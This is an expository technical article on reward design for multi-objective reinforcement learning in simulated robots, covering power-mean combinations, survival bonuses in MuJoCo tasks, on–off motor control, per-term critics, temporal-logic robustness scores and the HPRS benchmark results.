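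The formula also implies that if the combined value is y, no single fulfilment can be below [n(y^p − 1) + 1]^(1/p), a floor that becomes yⁿ for the geometric mean. The table shows the results of several settings for the earlier lopsided and balanced policies, along with the floor for two goals.

| Way of combining two scores | Lopsided policy (0.9 and 0.1) | Balanced policy (0.45 and 0.45) | Floor when the combined value is 0.5 | Floor when the combined value is 0.9 |
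|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| p = −2 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

El Mabsout and colleagues give 0.38 as the floor for a combined value of 0.9 at p = −2, but their own formula gives 0.83. The 0.38 figure is the floor for a combined value of 0.5. The correction matters because the operators barely differ at high values, where a policy that averages 0.9 on two goals cannot be neglecting either. The stricter settings are useful mainly for mediocre policies, which every agent has early in training.

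A small model in the same paper shows why maximizing a sum can leave one goal entirely unmet. Two efforts, b₀ and b₁, each between 0 and 1, interfere with each other, so the goals' fulfilments are f₀ = b₀(1 − αb₁) and f₁ = b₁(1 − αb₀). At full competition, α = 1, the sum is highest when one effort is 1 and the other is 0, which gives fulfilments of 1 and 0. The geometric mean is highest when both efforts are 0.5, which gives fulfilments of 0.25 each. El Mabsout and colleagues conclude that under competition a sum behaves like "or". Weighting the sum would not make it favour the compromise. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise scores 0.25, while putting all the effort into the more heavily weighted goal scores at least 0.5. However, the compromise halves the unweighted total, so a designer who can do without one of the goals would be right to reject it.

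To set priorities, the logic uses the shift that Mysore and colleagues had noticed. An offset δ above zero replaces f with (f + δ)/(1 + δ), which raises the bottom of the scale and leaves the top at 1. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, El Mabsout and colleagues give fuel saving an offset of 0.5, so its score runs from 0.33 to 1. Nearness to the landing pad has no offset, so its score can reduce the whole product to zero. They call this a form of lexicographic ordering, but it is looser than a strict ranking. Under the geometric mean, moving from the worst fuel use to the best triples the fuel factor, which is enough to compensate for a fall in the nearness score from 0.9 to 0.3.

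Exponents can also act as weights. The Pendulum reward squares the angle score, which doubles that score's influence on the product. According to the paper, the pole would still end up upright without the square, only more slowly.

The biggest change from RE+AL is when the scores are combined. RE+AL multiplies them at every step and adds up the results. The new algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient, extends DDPG with a critic that predicts the long-run fulfilment of each goal separately, and it applies the logic to those predictions. If an agent alternates between perfect speed with no energy saving and perfect energy saving with no speed, the geometric mean of its scores is 0 at every step. Over the long run, each goal is half fulfilled, so the geometric mean is 0.5. Combining the predictions lets an agent spend energy now to save more later, but it would also allow occasional bursts of violent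 switching, even if they would destroy the motor.

The method depends on accurate predictions, because the agent neglects a goal that looks satisfied only because its value is overestimated. In a stress test on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average prediction error reached 0.627 on the scale from 0 to 1. Training the critic partly on returns the agent had actually obtained reduced the error to 0.146.

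El Mabsout and colleagues scored their agents on the benchmarks' original rewards. Balanced Policy Gradient reached 200 points on Lunar Lander in 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ, a recent algorithm built for fast learning, and 128,000 for DDPG. On Hopper, it reached 2,000 points in 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for CrossQ and 154,400 for DDPG. These figures measure learning speed, and the researchers acknowledge lower final performance as a limitation. The figures also compare whole algorithms, which differ in more than how they combine goals.

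A narrower test on Hopper kept the algorithm and removed the logic. After 48,000 steps, ten runs with the logic averaged 2,289 points on the original reward, and ten without it averaged 750. Agents trained without the logic often stood still, which scores about 1,000 points because the original reward includes points for every step the robot stays up. Hopping scores higher, so the agents that stood still had failed to learn the best policy even under the original summed reward. Under the logical specification, standing still had a fulfilment of 0.000038, largely because the specification required every limb to move forward and had no separate reward for staying up. A plain sum of the same fulfilments would also have given standing still a lower score, so the test measures the combined effect of the new terms and the new operator.

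## Simulated walking robots that must stay upright, move fast and save effort

Hopper, the one-legged robot that often stood still in El Mabsout and colleagues' test, is one of several simulated robots that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. Two others are Ant, which has four legs, and Humanoid, which has two legs and two arms. The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the standard versions come with Gymnasium, a free software library. At each step, the agent sets a torque on every joint. Hopper has three joints it can control this way, Ant has eight and Humanoid has 17. The robot should move forward as fast as it can without falling. By default, an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps.

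The reward at each step is

r = survival bonus + w_v × forward speed − w_e × (sum of squared torques) − w_c × (sum of squared contact forces)

The reference pages Gymnasium's *Hopper*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* give the default weights, and the torque limits determine how large the effort penalty can get.

| | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus per step | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Points per step for each metre per second | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
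| Effort weight | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Torque limit on each joint | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Effort penalty per step with every joint at its limit | 0.003 | 4 | 0.272 |
| Contact weight | no such term | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

The contact term penalises large forces on the body. In Humanoid, a single force of 400 newtons, about the weight of a 40-kilogram person, subtracts 0.08 points from the reward. In Ant, the formula clips each of 78 force readings to between −1 and 1, so the penalty cannot exceed 0.039 points per step. The robot weighs 911 grams, so each foot carries about 2.2 newtons when it stands still, which is already above the limit. A harder landing on the same foot therefore doesn't increase the penalty for vertical force.

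### What each term contributes to a trained robot's return

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained all three robots on early versions of the tasks. We can use their scores to roughly split the return if we apply the current weights, assume the robot stays up for all 1,000 steps and leave out the contact term.

| Trained policy | Return | Survival | Speed | Effort |
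|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,306 | 30% | 70% | at most −0.1% |
| Ant, with every joint at half torque | 3,580 | 28% | 100% | −28% |
| Humanoid, at the score they counted as success | 6,000 | 83% | 17–21% | 0 to −5% |
| Humanoid, best policies | 11,500 | 43% | 57–59% | 0 to −2% |

The Ant row assumes half torque because that robot's effort penalty could be as high as 4,000 points per episode. At half torque, the penalty is 1 point per step, which exactly cancels the survival bonus. For the other two robots, the effort penalty barely changes the total reward.

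These shares do not measure how much a term affects behaviour. Two humanoids that stay up collect the same 5,000 points for survival, so the bonus cancels when we compare them, as the crash terms did for the two cars. The bonus matters a great deal when we compare a robot that falls with one that doesn't, and most comparisons early in training are of that kind.

### Contact forces that were always zero

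For a while, some people unknowingly trained Ant and Humanoid with no contact penalty. In the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user pointed out that the last 84 of Ant's 111 observations, which hold the contact forces, were zero even though the robot was touching the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid under MuJoCo 2.0. The reward formula calculates the contact penalty from those forces, so the penalty was zero too.

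Gymnasium still warns of this fault in task versions up to v3. Version 4 left the contact penalty out of Ant by default, and according to Gymnasium a separate bug set it to zero in Humanoid. Version 5 restored the penalty in both tasks.

The maintainers discussed Ant's default in an issue, which Lightrun has reproduced as *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*. One maintainer said they had made contact forces optional because they had "observed successful learning" without them. A contributor objected that the comparison behind the decision had used one reward function with the penalty and another without it, and the maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong.

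So Ant can learn to walk without the contact term. This is unsurprising, since the term can subtract at most 39 points per episode, about 1% of a return of 3,580. That arithmetic is better evidence that the term hardly matters than the original fault is, because the fault removed the observations along with the penalty, and nobody in either discussion compared how hard the robots landed with and without the penalty.

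### Standing still for 5,000 points

A humanoid that stands still for a whole episode earns 5,000 points, minus a little for the torques that hold it up. Mania and colleagues used a very simple algorithm to train policies that compute each torque as a weighted sum of the observations. The algorithm tries random changes to the weights, along with their opposites, and moves the policy towards whichever of each pair scored higher. With the standard reward, it found policies that stood still for a thousand steps.

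To learn to run, a robot first has to try movements that make it fall, and the survival bonus makes those attempts score far worse than standing still. Suppose a humanoid dashes forward at 5 metres per second and falls after 100 steps. It earns 625 points for speed and 500 for survival, a total of 1,125, while standing still earns 5,000. Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only to score the finished policies. Without the bonus, the dash earns 625 points and standing still earns slightly less than zero. The robot still has a reason to stay up, because a fall ends the episode and stops it from earning more for speed.

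With this change, their best humanoids averaged more than 11,500 points, which they describe as the highest reward in the literature at the time. Running therefore scores more than twice as much as standing still, even under the original reward. The survival bonus masked speed during learning, but it did not make standing still the optimal behavior.

The bonus also distorted how researchers reported progress. Earlier papers had counted the episodes an algorithm needed to reach 2,500 or 5,280 points on Humanoid. A robot that stands for 500 steps and then falls gets 2,500 points. Reaching 5,280 takes an average speed of only about 0.22 metres per second, plus a little more to offset the effort penalty. Mania and colleagues argued that such thresholds are poor measures of locomotion and used 6,000, which takes at least 0.8 metres per second.

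Removing the bonus can create another problem where the penalty for effort is large. An ant that flails at half torque without getting anywhere loses a point per step, so without the bonus it would score higher by ending the episode early. Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers added the bonus to help agents that choose their actions partly at random, since the randomness keeps those agents moving anyway. If so, a bonus that suited one kind of algorithm trapped another. It was still causing problems in 2025, when El Mabsout and colleagues' agents collected their 1,000 points for standing still on Hopper.

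### Motors that run only at full power

Robots that do learn to move often switch each motor between full power in one direction and full power in the other. Engineers call this bang-bang, or on–off, control. It wears out real machines, and an effort penalty should discourage it.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain the habit with a result from control theory. In many mechanical systems, a small extra torque changes the motion in proportion to its size. Let k be the future reward gained per unit of torque at a given moment. The best torque a is then the one that maximises k·a − c(a), where c is the cost of effort, and its form depends on c:

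- With no cost, k·a is a straight line, so the best torque is always at one limit or the other.
- With a cost of |a|, the best torque is zero when k is between −1 and 1, and at a limit otherwise.
- With a cost of a², moderate torques can be best.

The standard Gymnasium tasks use the squared form, so a moderate torque can be the best choice, but only if the penalty's weight w is large enough. If each unit of torque adds k points and the penalty for torque a is w·a², the best torque is k/(2w), up to the limit L, which it reaches when k is 2wL. For Hopper that threshold is 0.002 points per unit of torque, so full power is best if a unit of torque adds just over 2 millimetres per second to the robot's speed for a single step. The threshold is 0.08 for Humanoid and 1 for Ant, so Ant is the only one of the three where the default penalty has much chance of restraining the motors.

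Seyde and colleagues tested on–off control directly on eight tasks from a different collection, the DeepMind Control Suite. Most agents draw each action from a bell curve, so they can choose any torque. For four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, they replaced the bell curve with a coin toss for each joint that allowed only the minimum or maximum torque. The restricted agents generally performed about as well as the unrestricted ones. Exceptions included SAC on balancing a pole on a cart, where the coin-toss policies could settle on a behavior too early.

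The unrestricted agents had mostly learned to use extreme torques, especially on the walking tasks. On the cart-and-pole task, which penalizes effort, the agent used full power to swing the pole up and then near-zero torques to hold it there. To rule out that on–off agents did well only because coin tosses helped them explore, Seyde and colleagues also trained on–off students to copy finished bell-curve agents. The students did well on every task tried except Humanoid, so the originals' moderate torques had contributed little on the other tasks.

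Only two of the eight tasks had an effort cost in their reward, so a dominant term could not have masked effort in the other six. The agents did what they were rewarded for, and the simulated motors never wear out.

### Raising the price of effort

The obvious remedy is a larger effort penalty, and Seyde and colleagues tried several. On a pendulum that has to swing upright, the unrestricted agent did better than the on–off agent under a squared effort penalty, because the on–off agent kept using full power when the pendulum needed almost none. On a four-legged runner and a two-legged walker, they penalised the size of the torques, the change in torque from one step to the next, or both. For the second penalty, they added the previous action to the agent's observations, which the Neuroflight agent did not have. The movements became gentler and smoother as intended, but the gaits were only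 slightly more robust to faulty sensors, and the four-legged runner could score lower on its original task.

The penalty did much more damage when rewards were rare. The experimenters took three tasks and paid the agent only for doing fairly well, so an untrained agent earned nothing. They then subtracted

0.5 × (sum of squared torques) / (number of joints)

at each step. Full power on every joint cost 0.5 points, half of the most that a step of the sparse walking tasks could pay. The unrestricted agents learned to save effort and ended with returns of about zero. They could reduce the penalty at once, whereas they would have had to spend effort for a long time before they found any reward for moving. Here the secondary requirement masked the main goal.

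The on–off agents solved the same tasks. Every torque they could choose was at a limit, so they lost 0.5 points per step whatever they did. This penalty cancelled out of every comparison, so it could neither discourage exploration nor reduce effort.

An effort weight can therefore be too small to change the motors' behaviour or large enough to stop the robot from learning to move, and the useful range depends on the stage of training. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends that people who load their own robot into the standard tasks start with an effort weight of zero and raise it as needed. This lets the robot learn to walk first, although a gait learned without an effort penalty may be hard to change later.

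### A separate value estimate for each term

A designer who looks only at the total return cannot tell which term is steering the robot. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the terms apart inside the critic. An ordinary critic predicts one number, Q(s, a), the expected return after action a in situation s under the current policy. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this number splits term by term, as the expected return of a whole episode does:

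Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

Each Qᵢ is the expected return from one reward term. The critic has one output per term and learns each from that term's rewards. The policy still maximises the weighted total, so in theory the agent's goal stays the same.

In practice the extra predictions made learning harder. The simplest version, built on SAC, scored clearly below ordinary SAC across eight simulated tasks. MacGlashan and colleagues needed two corrections. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimation. Choosing the lower prediction separately for each term makes the total too low, so the first correction takes all the predictions from the critic with the lower total. The second adjusts the updates so that learning one term's value does not undo what the network has learned about another. With both corrections, the method slightly outperformed SAC on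 average, though its scores varied more. The second correction was essential on Ant. Falls were rare there, which led to large prediction errors and conflicts between the terms.

The separate estimates make it possible to measure a term's influence, which MacGlashan and colleagues define as the distance between the best action under the full reward and the best action once that term is removed:

Iᵢ(s) = ‖a*(s) − a*₋ᵢ(s)‖

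Computing each reward term's influence on the policy exactly would mean training a new agent for every term. The approximation instead removes the term from the current critic's total and compares the direction of the policy update with and without it.

In the paper's example, two of the three reward terms have little influence, for unrelated reasons. One favours a particular action, but another term outweighs it. The second adds a lot to the total reward, but almost the same amount whatever the agent does.

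Applying the definition to invented critic estimates based on Humanoid's weights illustrates the difference. One joint has a torque a between −0.4 and 0.4. During steady running, the critic predicts 500 points for survival at any torque, 100 + 2a for speed and −0.1a² for effort. In a stumble, staying up depends on the torque, so the survival estimate becomes 300 − 200(a − 0.1)² and the others stay the same.

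| Term removed | Best torque, running | Influence, running | Best torque, stumbling | Influence, stumbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | | 0.105 | |
| Survival | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.295 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Effort | 0.40 | 0 | 0.105 | about 0 |

While the robot runs, the survival bonus makes up over 80% of the predicted total but has no influence on the torque, so doubling it would change nothing. Effort also has no influence, but only because speed outweighs it, so a larger effort weight would help. The best torque falls below the limit once that weight exceeds 2.5, which is 25 times the default. During the stumble, survival almost completely determines the torque, which is presumably what the designer wants. Stumbles are rare, so an average over a whole episode could hide this effect.

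Low influence alone doesn't show whether a term is masked at the optimum or in learning, because the critic's estimates describe the current policy. If a robot has only ever stood still, its speed estimate will be nearly flat, and speed will appear to have little influence even if running would earn a high reward. MacGlashan and colleagues also use the separate estimates to find terms that hold back exploration, then add those terms to the policy's objective gradually. Since the weights stay outside the individual estimates, a designer can change them without discarding what the critic has learned. For the standing humanoid, introducing the survival bonus gradually would be a gentler alternative to removing it.

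The method requires a task that reports its reward terms separately. The standard Gymnasium tasks now list these terms alongside the total reward. MO-Gymnasium's *mo humanoid*, a variant of Humanoid, returns forward speed and effort as two numbers and leaves the weighting to the user.

### Equal updates, or many weightings

Separate critics can replace the weighted sum as well as diagnose the problem. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2023) use them this way in *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control*. They train animated human figures to do several things at once, such as walking to a target while aiming a weapon, with each part of the body imitating a different recording. Choosing weights for so many goals by hand takes a lot of trial and error, because a small change can alter the whole motion. They instead give each goal its own critic and rescale each goal's contribution to the policy update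 so that all goals have equal influence. One policy trained this way learned to combine two recorded motions with two task goals.

This rescaling prevents a term from dominating just because its numbers are large. It would cancel a 1,000-fold increase in the effort penalty, but it would also cancel any weight the designer chose for a good reason. Equal strength is a reasonable default for an animated figure whose arms and legs matter equally, but not for a robot that should put staying upright first. Like dividing each term by its standard deviation, the rescaling can also amplify noise, for instance in the survival estimates of a robot that no longer falls.

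The more recent method of Nauman and colleagues keeps the weights and trains one agent under many variations of them. The agent always acts under the designer's original weights, but about half of its training examples have rewards recomputed under other weights. The method improved the final score by 10% on nine tasks where the agent sees only camera images, about as much as on the 23 control tasks.

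A second version uses the rewards of related tasks instead of altered weights, so an agent learning to run also learns from the same experience how standing or walking would have been rewarded. On a set of simulated dogs, this version reached 80% performance after about 200,000 steps, 2.3 times as fast as the same learner without the added rewards. Performance dropped significantly when the agent received no information about which reward applied, but three ways of supplying that information worked about equally well.

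A designer can also change the weights after training and watch the behaviour change. If a robot's motors run too hard, the designer can try different effort weights without retraining the robot for each one. Exploring under many weightings made the agent easier to steer, but it did less well on the original task.

How much this can fix depends on the range of weights. Nauman and colleagues' factors of 0.25 to 4 could change the ratio between the effort and speed weights at most sixteenfold, but in the running humanoid above, effort begins to matter only at 25 times its default weight. An agent trained on Nauman's range would never have seen an example in which it was worth slowing down to save effort.

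## Eight robotics tasks with ranked safety, target and comfort requirements

The remedies so far all require the designer to choose numbers, such as a weight, an exponent or the error that counts as complete failure. Some researchers instead write the requirements as formal rules and let a program derive the reward from them. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, compared three such programs on eight simulated robotics tasks. Two failed on almost every task. The researchers suggest this is partly because "the dominant requirement could mask out the others", even after adequate normalisation. This explanation is about rewards built from temporal logic, which score a set of rules by the one least satisfied. The researchers tested weighted sums separately and explain the failures of those rewards differently.

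The running example is a small racing car with seven requirements. It must not hit the walls, and its target is to complete a lap within a time limit. It should also stay near the centre of the track, keep above a minimum speed and below a maximum, steer gently and send smooth commands to its motors. These requirements can conflict. A car that never drops below the minimum speed and never exceeds the comfortable steering angle cannot take a tight bend, so it hits the wall.

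### Scoring a drive by its worst moment

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. A basic rule compares a quantity with a limit, for example "the distance to the wall is above zero". Each rule has a margin, which is positive if the rule holds and negative if it fails. The size of the margin shows how far the quantity is from the limit. Longer rules get their margins from shorter ones:

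- "A and B" takes the lower of the two margins, and "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Always A" takes the lowest margin of A over the whole period, and "eventually A" takes the highest.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.

The final number is attractive as a reward because it rises as the agent gets closer to meeting the specification and is positive exactly when every rule holds.

Suppose three rules must all hold and their margins are 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6. The score is the lowest margin, 0.05. Only improving the first margin raises the learner's score, until that margin passes 0.4 and the second becomes the lowest.

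Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, call this the masking effect. They use "locality" for the same problem in time, where the value at one moment determines the score. If a formula requires seven rules to hold at each of 300 steps, the score equals one of 2,100 margins. According to the paper, masking removes gradient information that an optimiser needs to improve a solution, and locality produces solutions that small disturbances can break.

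If the lowest margin can keep rising, masking only delays the learner, which will reach the other rules in turn. Masking becomes serious when one rule cannot be met. Suppose a bend is so tight that every car has to exceed the comfortable steering angle, and the best possible margin for that rule is −0.3. Because the score is the lowest margin, no drive can score above −0.3. If a car clips the wall in the same bend, its safety margin might fall from 0.5 to −0.05, but the score stays at −0.3. The comfort rule masks the collision even though all the margins run from −1 to 1.

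When the score is the lowest margin, normalisation can only change which margin that is. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. At position 6 and battery level 80 the margins are 1 and 50, so the score is 1, as it would be for any whole-number battery level from 31 to 100. They conclude that normalisation is essential. With their scaling the margins become 0.1 and 0.5, so the score is 0.1, and it stays at 0.1 for every battery level from 40 to 100. At this position, normalisation has only raised the battery level above which extra charge doesn't affect the score, from 31 to 40.

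Smoothing the minimum doesn't help much either. Some earlier researchers replaced it with a formula that has no sharp corners, so that they could use gradient methods:

smooth minimum = −(1/β) × ln(e^(−βm₁) + … + e^(−βmₙ))

Here the mᵢ are the margins, and a larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. At β = 10, which Mehdipour and colleagues used in one comparison, the score rises by 97% of a small gain on the first of the three rules above, but by only 0.4% of the same gain on the third.

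### Averages in place of the minimum

Mehdipour and colleagues propose a score that uses averages and still has the right sign. If every margin is positive, it is a geometric mean:

score = [(1 + m₁) × … × (1 + mₙ)]^(1/n) − 1

If any margin is zero or negative, the score is the sum of the negative margins divided by n. When all margins are positive, the formula gives 0.55 for two rules with margins of 0.2 and 1 but 0.2 when both margins are 0.2, although the minimum is the same. With margins of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.33, and it rises to 0.41 if the last margin improves to 0.9.

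In one test, a simulated robot had to visit two regions in turn while random noise disturbed its commands. Plans that maximised a smoothed minimum failed 58% of the time, compared with 41% for plans that maximised the mean-based score. One good moment in each region is enough for a high smoothed minimum, so those plans touched each region once. The mean-based score also rewards staying longer, which leaves room for error. The robot followed precomputed plans, without reinforcement learning.

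The averages reduce masking but do not eliminate it. Suppose a third rule holds in the tight bend, where the steering margin is −0.3. Before the collision, the score stays at −0.3/3 = −0.1 as the safety margin shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, so near misses remain hidden. The collision lowers the score to about −0.117, so the average improves on the minimum. But steering slightly more sharply, with a margin of −0.35, would lower the score by the same amount, because the formula cannot rank safety above comfort.

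Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied the same difficulty for learning algorithms and called it the shadowing problem. They define shadow-lifting as the property that, when all margins are equal and nonzero, raising any one of them raises the score. The minimum lacks this property because, with three margins of 0.2, it rises only if all three do. The mean-based score has it. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) uses shadow-lifting as one of its tests for comparing such scores, several of which fail it.

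Varnai and Dimarogonas also designed a new score that is shadow-lifting and smoother than the mean-based one. They prove that with any score that has all the properties they want, improving a requirement can sometimes lower the score. With their settings, two requirements with margins of −1 score −1. Raising the second margin to −0.7 improves the score to about −0.93, but raising it further to 0, where the second requirement is met, lowers the score to −0.97.

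One experiment tested the three scores on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions. There were two ways to do this, but one required the robot to move faster than it could. The learner was given no guidance, a weak hint or a strong hint about the workable solution, and each combination of score and guidance was run 25 times.

| Score | Found a workable solution, no guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
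|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean-based | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New score | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the new score found a solution, it was 20–25% faster than the minimum. But without guidance the minimum found the workable solution most often, and the mean-based score did worst at every level of guidance. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect two causes for the mean-based score's poor results. It may reward large gains on single rules too much, which draws the learner towards the impossible solution, and it changes suddenly when a rule goes from met to broken. In the three-rule example, it falls from 0.31 to 0 as the first margin reaches zero. The test covers only one small task, but it shows that removing masking does not guarantee better learning.

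Keeping the temporal logic formulas out of the reward also avoids the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) describe the mismatch of units and magnitudes in these scores as well known. They trained drone controllers in 240 configurations and used temporal logic only to grade the results. They graded overshoot, steady error and response time separately, so a good figure for one could not hide a bad figure for another.

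### Multiplying each score by those ranked above it

In hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS), Berducci and colleagues sort each task's requirements into three classes. Safety rules must hold at every step, the single target is a state to reach, and comfort rules should hold as often as possible. A run counts as successful even if it breaks every comfort rule.

Each requirement has a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Target and comfort scores are continuous, falling from 1 when the requirement holds towards 0 as the violation approaches its worst possible value. For the racing car, the target score is the fraction of the lap completed.

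The method multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements and adds up the results. The total is the potential, Ψ. With one rule per class it is

Ψ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × comfort

With safety at 1, the target at 0.5 and comfort at 0.8, this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If there are several comfort rules, each adds its own term.

| Safety | Fraction of lap completed | Comfort | Potential |
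|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.62 |
| 0 | any | any | 0 |

Comfort adds little to the potential early in the lap. After a tenth of the lap, raising comfort from none to perfect adds 0.1, while near the finish it adds almost 1. Breaking a comfort rule cannot hide a collision, because the comfort score does not multiply the scores for higher-ranked requirements. In the drone's product reward, by contrast, a near-zero score on any goal suppressed the signal from all the others.

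However, the potential does not rank the target strictly above comfort. In the table, half a lap at a comfort score of 0.8 has the same potential as nine tenths of a lap with no comfort. The racing car has five comfort rules, so comfort can easily outweigh progress. If all five score 0.8, half a lap has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 3.5, whereas a completed lap that breaks all five as badly as possible has a potential of 2. Only safety has strict priority, since one collision reduces the potential to zero.

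### Does comfort change the goal or only guide the learning?

The agent does not receive the potential itself as its reward. It receives a simple base reward R, which is 1 when a step ends in a state that meets the target and 0 otherwise, plus the change in potential:

R′ = R + Ψ(new state) − Ψ(old state)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this technique, potential-based shaping, in 1999. An untrained car never finishes a lap, so it would have nothing to learn from with the base reward alone. The extra terms reward it for each bit of progress. Over an episode these terms nearly cancel, as the drone's tracking term did, leaving only the last potential minus the first. The shaping should therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this property highly attractive for robotics, but adds that most successful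 applications there have relied on simpler, direct rewards.

Berducci and colleagues prove that the best policy under R′ is also the best under R, which contains no comfort term. If the proof applies, comfort only guides the learning, and a perfectly trained agent gains nothing by driving a smooth lap instead of a jerky one. Comfort is then masked at the optimum by design.

Safety is not in R either. A collision ends the episode and prevents the car from finishing, but so does running out of time. Suppose one car finishes 95% of its laps and crashes in the other 5%, and a second finishes 94% and never crashes. The base reward gives the first car 0.95 and the second 0.94, although the stated ranking puts safety first. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) presented an earlier variant that treated safety as a separate constraint and used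 the potential only for the target and comfort.

The proof does not quite describe the training, partly because of how episodes end. All cars may start with the same potential, but they finish with different ones, so the last potential cancels only if the designer sets it to zero, which neither the formula nor the proof does. If the formula applies as written, a lap in the driving task that ends with every rule met leaves a potential of 7, and a crash leaves 0. The first car's expected total, before subtracting the common starting potential, is then 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. If the second car runs out of time halfway round with all its comfort rules met, it is left with a potential of 4 in those episodes, and its expected total is 0.94 × 8 + 0.06 × 4 = 7.76. The second car now scores higher, so the leftover potential restores the priority on safety. It also makes comfort matter, but only in the last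 instant of the drive.

The second detail is that training discounted rewards by 1% per step, while the proof assumes that later rewards count in full. With discounting, the changes in potential no longer cancel, so the agent keeps about 1% of the current potential at every step, just as the drone's tracking term left a penalty of 1% of the current error. For a car halfway round with 100 steps to go, meeting one comfort rule for the rest of the lap is worth about 0.45 points, and the base reward for finishing is worth 0.37. Comfort was therefore a real part of the goal during training. Subtracting the old potential from 0.99 times the new one would have removed this effect and much of the incentive to drive comfortably.

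### Six rewards on eight tasks

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), an early version of the work, covered five tasks. The 2025 version has eight:

- In cart-pole, a cart has to carry an upright pole past an obstacle that hangs over the track, which requires tipping the pole.
- A lunar lander has to avoid an obstacle near the landing pad.
- A two-legged walker crosses flat ground in one task and ground with holes and obstacles in another, the "hardcore" version.
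- A racing car drives a lap alone in one task and behind another car in the next.
- An ant and a humanoid walk to a goal.

Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with five other rewards. The first was the environment's own hand-made reward. The second, TLTL, joins all the requirements with "and" and gives the agent the resulting score for the whole episode. The third, BHNR, also comes from temporal logic, but it evaluates a sliding window of recent states to give more frequent feedback, and it uses a filtering method instead of TLTL's plain minimum. The last two were weighted sums. One weighted every requirement at 1, and the other weighted each safety rule at 1, the target at 0.5 and each comfort rule at 0.25.

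For each combination, they trained ten agents with different random seeds and tested each in 50 episodes. They used the SAC algorithm for six tasks and PPO for the ant and the humanoid. They had tuned SAC's settings on the hand-made rewards, which if anything favoured those rewards. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of test episodes in which the agent met every safety rule. The second is the percentage in which it also reached the target.

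| Task | Hand-made | TLTL | BHNR | Equal weights | Halving weights | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 87 / 78 | 31 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 94 / 90 | 88 / 78 | 92 / 87 |
| Lunar lander | 98 / 72 | 92 / 0 | 51 / 49 | 91 / 91 | 94 / 91 | 91 / 91 |
| Walker | 99 / 99 | 96 / 45 | 21 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 43 / 43 | 96 / 96 |
| Walker, hardcore | 84 / 29 | 98 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 7 / 3 | 6 / 3 | 85 / 85 |
| Driving alone | 74 / 74 | 38 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 99 / 69 | 96 / 75 | 97 / 73 |
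| Following a car | 97 / 97 | 94 / 12 | 31 / 0 | 74 / 73 | 82 / 81 | 100 / 99 |
| Ant | 96 / 96 | 97 / 0 | 43 / 0 | 85 / 73 | 94 / 7 | 90 / 90 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 99 | 99 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 99 / 74 |

HPRS agents were safe and reached the target in 87% of episodes, averaged over the eight tasks. The average was 81% for the hand-made rewards, 55% for equal weights, 47% for halving weights, 11% for TLTL and 6% for BHNR. Small differences between methods on a single task mean little, because one failed agent out of ten can change a result by ten percentage points.

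TLTL agents were usually safe but rarely reached the target. On five of the tasks, they met all the safety rules in at least 94% of episodes, but they reached the target in more than an eighth of episodes only on the flat-ground walker. This is consistent with masking by the minimum. Some comfort rules are so hard to meet that even the HPRS humanoids kept their joints within the desired limits on only 10% of steps and reached the desired speed on 1%. If the formula requires such rules to hold at every step, the worst comfort violation at any step sets the score, and walking to the goal may not raise it.

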